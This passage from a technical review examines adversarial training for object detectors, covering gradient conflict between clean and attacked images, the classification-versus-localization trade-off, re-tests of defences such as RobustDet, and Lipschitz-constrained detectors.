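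*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) shows that the normalization problem and gradient conflict are distinct. Blocking part of the gradient in a classifier removed the gradient conflict but also let the features of clean and attacked images drift further apart, which made the normalization problem worse.

RobustDet's backbone has no batch normalization, so it can't be affected by statistics that mix clean and attacked images. Zhang and Wang's SSD does use batch normalization, and because it trained only on attacked images, its stored averages describe those images. Some of its poor score on clean images may come from normalizing them with these averages. One could check this without retraining by recomputing the averages on clean images, keeping the weights fixed, and measuring mAP again. If the score rises substantially,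 part of the poor score came from the mismatched averages rather than from a conflict in learning.

### The same conflict in image classifiers

Xue, Wang and colleagues, in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, studied the clean gradient $g_c$ and the attacked gradient $g_a$ in classifiers. They measure conflict as

$$\mu = \|g_c\| \, \|g_a\| \left(1 - \cos(g_c, g_a)\right)$$

and derive an upper bound on it. For a small perturbation δ, the attacked gradient is approximately $g_c + H\delta$, where the matrix *H* describes how the weight gradient changes with the pixels. Substituting this gives

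$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|H\delta\|^2 - \left(\|g_c\| - \|g_a\|\right)^2\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{max}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

where $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H^\top H$. Doubling the budget therefore quadruples the bound. An upper bound doesn't prove that the conflict itself grows, so they also ran an experiment with a model simple enough for an exact attack, a linear classifier that separates images of the digits 1 and 2. There μ rose almost with the square of the budget, while accuracy fell on both clean and attacked images. Conflict need not have caused that fall, since a larger budget makes the problem harder anyway.

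μ can also be high when the gradients don't oppose each other. Two gradients of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 have a μ of 0.5, although a small gradient descent step on either loss lowers both.

Xue and colleagues adjust the mix of clean and attacked losses at every step instead of using fixed weights. They add enough of the clean gradient to the attacked one to raise the cosine between the result and the clean gradient to a target, such as 0.8, which favours clean images when the two gradients conflict. With that target and gradients of equal length, the clean gradient gets a weight of 0.47 when the cosine between the clean and attacked gradients is 0.6, 1.33 when it is 0, and 1.67 when it is −0.6. If that cosine is already above the target, the step uses the clean gradient alone.

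On CIFAR-10, the new method raised a classifier's clean accuracy from 82.4% with equal weights to 86.6%. Accuracy under PGD rose from 47.0% to 74.4%, which is surprising for a method that favours clean images. Other tests make this robustness gain look less secure than the clean gain. In the paper's 2024 preprint, AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, reduced accuracy to 35.2%, or to 24.7% with a target of 0.9. Under a targeted attack with a limit on the overall length of the perturbation, the new method and equal weights scored within 1.6 points of each other at all four budgets.

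*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the opposite for classifiers. It combines three gradients, from clean images, from attacked images, and from attacked images with slightly perturbed network weights. At each training step, it tries a small move along each gradient and measures the change in the classifier's margin on attacked images, meaning the true class's lead over its closest rival. It then picks coefficients for the gradients that add up to 1 but may be negative. The coefficient on the clean gradient soon became negative in almost every batch. Fixing that coefficient at 0.1 gave an accuracy of 84.9% on clean images and 55.5% under 20-step PGD, while fixing it at −0.2 gave 81.2% and 57.4%.

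Subtracting the clean gradient thus lowered clean accuracy and raised robustness. The combined gradient still usually pointed partly along the clean one, because the other two gradients overlap with it. Ye and colleagues measured this alignment with the entanglement formula, and late in training it averaged 0.73 in their mildest setting and 0.15 in their strongest. Most steps that made the classifier more robust would therefore also have lowered the clean loss slightly, so positive entanglement is better understood as shared learning than as interference.

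### Four gradients in a detector

An adversarially trained detector has four gradients to reconcile, one for each combination of task (classification or localization) and kind of image (clean or attacked), whereas a classifier has only two. Dong and colleagues believe that the conflict between clean and attacked images is worse for classification than for localization, but they infer this from a shaky comparison of how far each loss rises under attack. If they are right, the task and the kind of image both matter, and their account is compatible with Zhang and Wang's.

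Measuring only the total loss on each kind of image can misidentify the source of a conflict. Take a single shared weight with these gradients:

| | Clean images | Attacked images | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Localization loss | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Total loss | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The disagreement is entirely between classification and localization, since each task's gradient has the same sign on clean and attacked images. Classification has the larger gradient on clean images and localization has the larger one on attacked images, so the total loss has opposite gradients on the two kinds of image, which looks like Dong and colleagues' conflict. Separate weights for either the two kinds of image or the two tasks would remove this apparent conflict between clean and attacked images.

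Adding the gradients from clean and attacked images can also make the two tasks appear to conflict when they agree on each kind of image. For example, if the classification gradients are 3 on clean images and −1 on attacked ones, and the localization gradients are 1 and −3, the tasks' gradients have the same sign on each kind of image, but the sums are 2 for classification and −2 for localization.

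A detector version of Xue and colleagues' method would have the same limitation if it used only the total loss on clean images and the total loss on attacked images. It could change the weight of clean images relative to attacked ones, but not the weight of classification relative to localization. Separating the two tasks for both kinds of image gives four gradients, which need three relative weights. Computing all four takes more backward passes, but they are needed only for the shared backbone and could be computed on an occasional batch instead of every one. If $A_{cls}$ and $A_{loc}$ images count as separate kinds, there are six gradients.

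### Crossing the two accounts

No reported experiment varies both factors fully. A direct comparison would train four detectors from the same clean-trained weights, on the same mixture of clean and attacked images:

| Training attack | Same weights for all images | Separate weights for clean and attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Summed loss | Detector A | Detector B |
| Worse of two | Detector C | Detector D |

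RobustDet corresponds to detector D because Dong and colleagues' published code trains it with worse-of-two selection. Its results therefore can't show whether choosing between task attacks still matters once clean and attacked images have separate weights.

Existing work comes close if separate normalization statistics count as a mild form of separate weights. Xu and colleagues tested versions of A, C and D under attack and found that separate statistics changed the scores far more than the choice of training attack did. Chen, Xie and colleagues trained versions of B and D but did not attack them in that comparison.

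If the tasks are the main source of conflict, C should beat A under attack, and D should beat B by a similar margin. If the main source is the difference between clean and attacked images, B should beat A and D should beat C, both on clean images and under attack, and the choice of training attack should make little difference. The two sources could also interact. In the one-weight example, the tasks cause the total gradients to oppose each other, but separating clean from attacked images removes that opposition. Worse-of-two selection might therefore help A's design but not B's.

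Two more detectors would help interpret the results. One would have as many kernels as B and D but mix them in the same proportions for every image, to measure the effect of capacity. The other would receive the correct label, clean or attacked, in place of the discriminator's guess. No real system could have that information, but this detector would show how much separate weights can achieve when an attacker can't fool the discriminator. If this second detector is no more robust than one with shared weights, a better discriminator won't help.

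## Whether the findings survive stronger and shared tests

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers who tested their own defences with attacks they chose themselves. A few later studies compared several defences or training strategies under the same tests. They provide little evidence that the rule for combining the two losses matters much, and they discredit one defence.

### Re-testing three defences with one attack

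Li and colleagues used 20-step PGD to attack worse-of-two selection, Chen and colleagues' class-wise training, and RobustDet. Each step was a quarter of the budget, or 2 units at a budget of 8. They ran the attack on the classification loss, on the localization loss, and on Chen and colleagues' class-wise loss.

Li and colleagues tested the original RobustDet, using the weights that Dong and colleagues had released. Its mAP under $A_{cls}$ was 0.7, compared with the published 41.5. An undefended SSD scored 1.8 in Dong and colleagues' tests, so the defence seems to give no protection against this attack.

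The discriminator is probably the weak point. Winter and colleagues cite later research suggesting that it works mainly against strong perturbations. When the gradient changes sign between steps, an attack with small steps can change a pixel by less than the limit, for example by 4 instead of 8. The discriminator may classify such an image as clean.

RobustDet's collapse also weakens the case that interference between clean and attacked images is the main problem, because RobustDet had passed both of Dong and colleagues' tests for interference. Either removing the interference doesn't make a detector robust, or their attacked images were so easy to recognize that passing the tests was little evidence that the interference was gone.

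Li and colleagues trained new detectors for the other two defences, so they did not directly re-test the published ones. Their worse-of-two SSD scored 9.5 points lower than Zhang and Wang's under $A_{cls}$ but 6.2 points higher under $A_{loc}$. A harder test alone would not raise a score, so the two networks must differ.

When retrained under one recipe, both defences performed about as well as plain training on the summed loss. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, class-wise training had beaten summed-loss training by 5.1 points under $A_{cls}$ and 5.7 under $A_{loc}$. The earlier gap may have depended on training details unrelated to the two losses. However, Li and colleagues used their own version of worse-of-two selection, so the original rule might have performed better or worse.

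### The backbone adds more than the rule does

Li and colleagues got a much larger improvement by changing the backbone's starting weights. They started from an adversarially trained classifier instead of one trained on clean images, then adversarially trained the detector as before. Under $A_{cls}$, this added about 5 to 7 points for SSD and about 13 for Faster R-CNN, which had scored below 20. Switching between the summed loss and worse-of-two selection changed the scores by at most 1.5 points.

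This pre-training gives the backbone robust features, but it can't have trained the backbone to balance classification and localization, because a classifier doesn't predict boxes. The lack of robust features apparently hurt the detector more than a poor compromise between its losses did.

Comparing adversarial pre-training with a selection rule isn't entirely fair, because pre-training uses extra images and a lot of extra computation, while the rule uses only the detection data. Pre-training on labels should also help most against attacks on labels. A better backbone doesn't remove the conflict between the losses, if there is one. But it does limit how much attention the conflict deserves, because a researcher with a weak SSD would gain several times more from changing its starting weights than from changing the rule for selecting attacks.

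### Scoring the two tasks separately

Li and colleagues measured everything in mAP. Winter and colleagues added two scores that are meant to separate the two tasks:

- $AP_{loc}$ is average precision with all classes merged into one. A box around a cat counts as correct even if the detector calls it a dog.
- The classification success ratio (CSR) looks at each annotated object and takes the most confident detection that overlaps it with an IoU above 0.5. The ratio is the number of objects for which that detection has the right label, divided by the number of all annotated objects.

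CSR and $AP_{loc}$ only partly separate classification from localization. Suppose an image set has 100 objects, and the detector finds 60 and labels 54 of those correctly. The CSR is 54%, although 90% of the objects it found have the right label. Dividing by the 60 found objects would isolate labeling better. $AP_{loc}$ also depends on more than position, because it ranks boxes by confidence and penalizes boxes where there is no object.

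Still, the benchmark's attacks clearly have different effects. EBAD (ensemble-based black-box attacks on dense prediction) is designed to make the detector mislabel objects. With a budget of 50, it lowered the CSR of an undefended YOLOv3 from 85.8 to 41.7, but $AP_{loc}$ only from 79.6 to 64.0. OSFD (object-aware significant feature distortion) distorts the features inside the network without targeting a particular kind of error. It lowered the CSR to 25.6 and $AP_{loc}$ to 5.2. So EBAD mostly harms classification, while OSFD harms both tasks, especially localization.

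### Training on mixtures of attacks

Winter and colleagues took a YOLOv3 and a Faster R-CNN trained on MS-COCO and fine-tuned them on attacked images from PASCAL VOC. No mixture contained two attacked versions of the same image, so every training set had the same number of images. The table gives mAP on clean images and under the two attacks, each crafted with the detector in question.

| Training images | YOLOv3, clean | YOLOv3, EBAD | YOLOv3, OSFD | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, EBAD | Faster R-CNN, OSFD |
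|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 80.4 | 30.2 | 3.6 |
| EBAD only | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 74.9 | 64.5 | 33.7 |
| OSFD only | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 74.5 | 51.5 | 67.4 |
| 75% EBAD, 25% OSFD | 70.8 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 72.4 | 64.8 | 60.6 |
| 50% of each | 71.9 | 65.2 | 67.2 | 73.5 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| 25% EBAD, 75% OSFD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 62.1 | 65.8 |

A detector trained on only EBAD or only OSFD is seriously weak against the other attack, but detectors trained on a mixture of the two are not. When a quarter of the mixture is EBAD images, YOLOv3 comes within 1.2 points of the EBAD specialist under EBAD and within 0.2 of the OSFD specialist under OSFD. It also does better than either specialist against the context-aware attack (CAA), which was not in the mixture. It scored 69.6 under CAA, compared with 66.8 and 65.1 for the specialists and 66.3 for a detector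 trained on CAA itself.

A severe conflict between classification and localization robustness would have made the mixtures mediocre at both. Further evidence against such a conflict is that training only on EBAD, an attack on labels, made both detectors much better at finding objects under a different attack, OSFD. It raised $AP_{loc}$ under OSFD from 5.2 to 57.5 for YOLOv3 and from 2.5 to 41.0 for Faster R-CNN.

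As the share of EBAD images in the training mixture rises from 25% to 75%, the EBAD score rises by 1.4 points for YOLOv3 and 2.7 for Faster R-CNN, while the OSFD score falls by 3.4 and 5.2 points, respectively. These small changes could reflect a mild trade-off, but a detector trained on fewer OSFD images should resist OSFD less well even without one.

Winter and colleagues also mixed OSFD images with clean ones, which makes it possible to separate these explanations by comparing training sets that have the same share of OSFD images but differ in the rest. The table shows mAP under OSFD.

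| Share of OSFD images | YOLOv3, rest clean | YOLOv3, rest EBAD | Faster R-CNN, rest clean | Faster R-CNN, rest EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.1 | 65.5 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| 50% | 66.0 | 67.2 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| 75% | 67.8 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 65.8 |

Replacing clean images with EBAD images raised robustness to OSFD in five of the six comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. For Faster R-CNN, reducing the share of OSFD images from 100% to 75% lowered it by 1.6 points, whether the remaining images were clean or attacked with EBAD. Most of the trade-off in the first table therefore probably comes from the number of examples of each attack. If images attacked one way interfere with learning from those attacked the other way, they do so no more than clean images.

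Winter and colleagues did not run the reverse comparison, which would mix clean images with EBAD images at a budget of 50. OSFD images might reduce robustness to label attacks more than EBAD images reduce robustness to OSFD.

### Why a mild conflict remains possible

EBAD and OSFD differ from $A_{cls}$ and $A_{loc}$. OSFD also changes labels, so training on it exposes a detector to some label errors, and the two attacks overlap more than two single-loss attacks might. No attack in the benchmark is designed only to move boxes, so the benchmark could miss a conflict specific to box coordinates, particularly at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

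Winter and colleagues also depart from ordinary adversarial training by generating their attacked images in advance and training the detector on that fixed set. They don't say whether they crafted new test images against the hardened detectors, but the scores suggest they did not. A hardened detector that keeps 66 mAP under a fresh attack with a budget of 50 would be very surprising, given that Li and colleagues' hardened detectors score about 20 at a budget of 8.

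Test images crafted against one detector can make another look far more robust than it is. In another experiment, Winter and colleagues used one implementation of YOLOv3 to craft images with the untargeted version of TOG, a set of attacks that follow the gradients of the detector's losses. The images cut that detector's mAP from 78.7 to 1.9, but they cut the mAP of a second implementation of the same architecture only from 75.8 to 59.5. Adversarial training also changes a detector's weights, so some of the gains in the mixture experiments may disappear when the attacker has access to the new weights.

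The mixtures therefore show that one detector can learn to handle two quite different sets of attacked images. A harder test is whether it can resist two attackers who each keep adapting to it, and a conflict over limited capacity would be most likely to appear there.

### Constraining everything except the box head

Lébé and colleagues did craft their attacks against the finished detectors. Their detector, LipSSD, applies a Lipschitz constraint to every layer outside the box head. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the layers together can't either, so the network's output changes by no more than the length of the perturbation. LipSSD doesn't fully meet this condition, because one pooling layer can triple the distance.

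Even without adversarial training, the constraint helped against both $A_{loc}$ and other attacks. With the perturbation's length limited to 3, it raised mAP from 1.8 to 16.6 under $A_{cls}$ and from 0.0 to 25.7 under DAG. Under three targeted versions of TOG, which make objects vanish, add false ones or change labels, mAP rose from about 2 or less to between 37 and 52.

The gain under $A_{loc}$ suggests that the shared layers are a source of weakness, but it doesn't rule out the box head as another. Lébé and colleagues left the box head unconstrained because researchers don't yet know how well constrained networks can predict continuous quantities such as coordinates. To locate the weakness, they would also need to test a version with only the backbone constrained and one with the box head constrained too.

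A second experiment changed only the classification loss, replacing the usual cross-entropy of the class scores *f* with

$$L_{cls}^{\tau} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\text{CE}(\tau f,\, y)$$

The temperature τ controls how large a lead the correct class needs. Against a single rival, the correct class needs a lead of 2.2 to reach a probability of 0.9 when τ is 1, and a lead of 4.4 when τ is 0.5. If a network's output can change only gradually as its input changes, a larger lead takes a larger perturbation to overturn. Lowering τ made the detector less accurate on clean images but more robust, including under $A_{loc}$, although the localization loss had not changed.

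If the two kinds of robustness competed, emphasizing robust labels more should have reduced robustness to localization attacks. Lébé and colleagues suggest that the temperature changes the features in the backbone, citing Li and colleagues' results. Steadier class scores could also explain part of the effect.

### Attacks that training did not include

Lébé and colleagues then combined the constraint with worse-of-two selection. They used a looser version of LipSSD that multiplies the output of each convolutional layer by a fixed factor, giving up some robustness for accuracy. Attacks had a length of at most 1 in training and at most 5 in testing. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 300 by 300 image by 8/255 gives a length of about 16, so these scores can't be compared directly with those at the usual budget.

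| Detector | Clean | $A_{cls}$ | $A_{loc}$ | DAG | TOG, false objects | TOG, vanishing | TOG, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Loosely constrained SSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| SSD, worse of two | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| Loosely constrained SSD, worse of two | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

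Most of the robustness to such large perturbations comes from adversarial training, and the loose constraint provides little by itself. Of the two adversarially trained detectors, the ordinary SSD does better under $A_{cls}$ and $A_{loc}$, the attacks that both were trained on, but the constrained one does better under the other four attacks, by 1.6 to 15.3 points.

Many comparisons between training rules use only the attacks $A_{cls}$ and $A_{loc}$. A detector that scores a point or two higher on these may be better adapted to those two attacks without being more robust in general.

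Batch normalization made a bigger difference than that. Lébé and colleagues first followed Zhang and Wang's procedure with a batch-normalized SSD, which scored 46.6 on clean images, 7.5 under $A_{cls}$ and 24.9 under $A_{loc}$. The version without batch normalization, in the third row of the table, scored 17.5, 9.3 and 8.4 points higher. It isn't clear whether both used the same optimizer, so normalization may not explain the whole difference. But the improvement on clean images fits the suspicion that mismatched averages caused some of the poor clean accuracy in 2019.

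### The runway images

The difference is slight for SSD but large for FCOS, to which Lébé and colleagues applied a similar constraint, on their runway images, where localization is the weaker task. The scores below are for perturbations of length 1.

| Detector | KITTI, $A_{cls}$ | KITTI, $A_{loc}$ | Runways, $A_{cls}$ | Runways, $A_{loc}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 35.1 | 36.9 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
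| Constrained FCOS | 69.0 | 70.7 | 67.1 | 37.4 |

The unconstrained final layer for the box coordinates can't fully explain why the constrained FCOS remains weak under $A_{loc}$ on the runways. The same layer is unconstrained on KITTI, where the two scores are nearly equal, and localization was already the weaker task in the ordinary FCOS. Small objects and a single class seem to matter more than the design of the head. A training rule that favours classification attacks could give excellent results on PASCAL VOC but be a poor choice for an aircraft.

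### Gaps that most of the evidence shares

Most of the direct comparisons between training on $A_{cls}$, on $A_{loc}$ and on both use SSD and PASCAL VOC. Newer architectures may behave differently, and the shared benchmark doesn't yet show how. DINO, a transformer-based detector, lost less than 5% of its mAP to EBAD and CAA and at most 40% to OSFD. But Winter and colleagues crafted none of those attacks on DINO, so its scores mostly measure how well the attacks transfer from other detectors. Lébé and colleagues excluded transformers because nobody has a good way to apply their constraint to self-attention, the operation transformers depend on.

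Another common problem is that methods are trained only once. Winter and colleagues' YOLOv3 scored 71.8 on clean images after training on half OSFD and half clean images, and 73.5 after training on OSFD alone. Training on more clean images should raise the clean score, so a difference of about 2 points may well be due to chance. Many of the reported gaps between the summed loss and worse-of-two selection are smaller than that. Training each method three times would take less work than inventing another method, and would do more to settle whether these gaps are real.

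Few researchers adapt their attack to the defence. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) re-tested 11 defences against adversarial patches, which are visible patterns confined to a small area, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *PBCAT* that patch defences without adversarial training can be vulnerable to such attacks. RobustDet failed under a much simpler test, a change of step size.

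An adaptive attacker facing a detector trained with worse-of-two selection would try combinations of the two training attacks. The attacker could maximize $L_{cls} + w L_{loc}$ for a range of weights *w*, from several random starts, and keep the image that most damages the final detections. In the four-pixel example, the uniform brightening that harms both tasks appears only at intermediate weights. Chen and colleagues' joint attack with a cap for each object comes closest to this test. It did no more damage than $A_{cls}$ alone, but they report it for only two hardened detectors, both SSDs.
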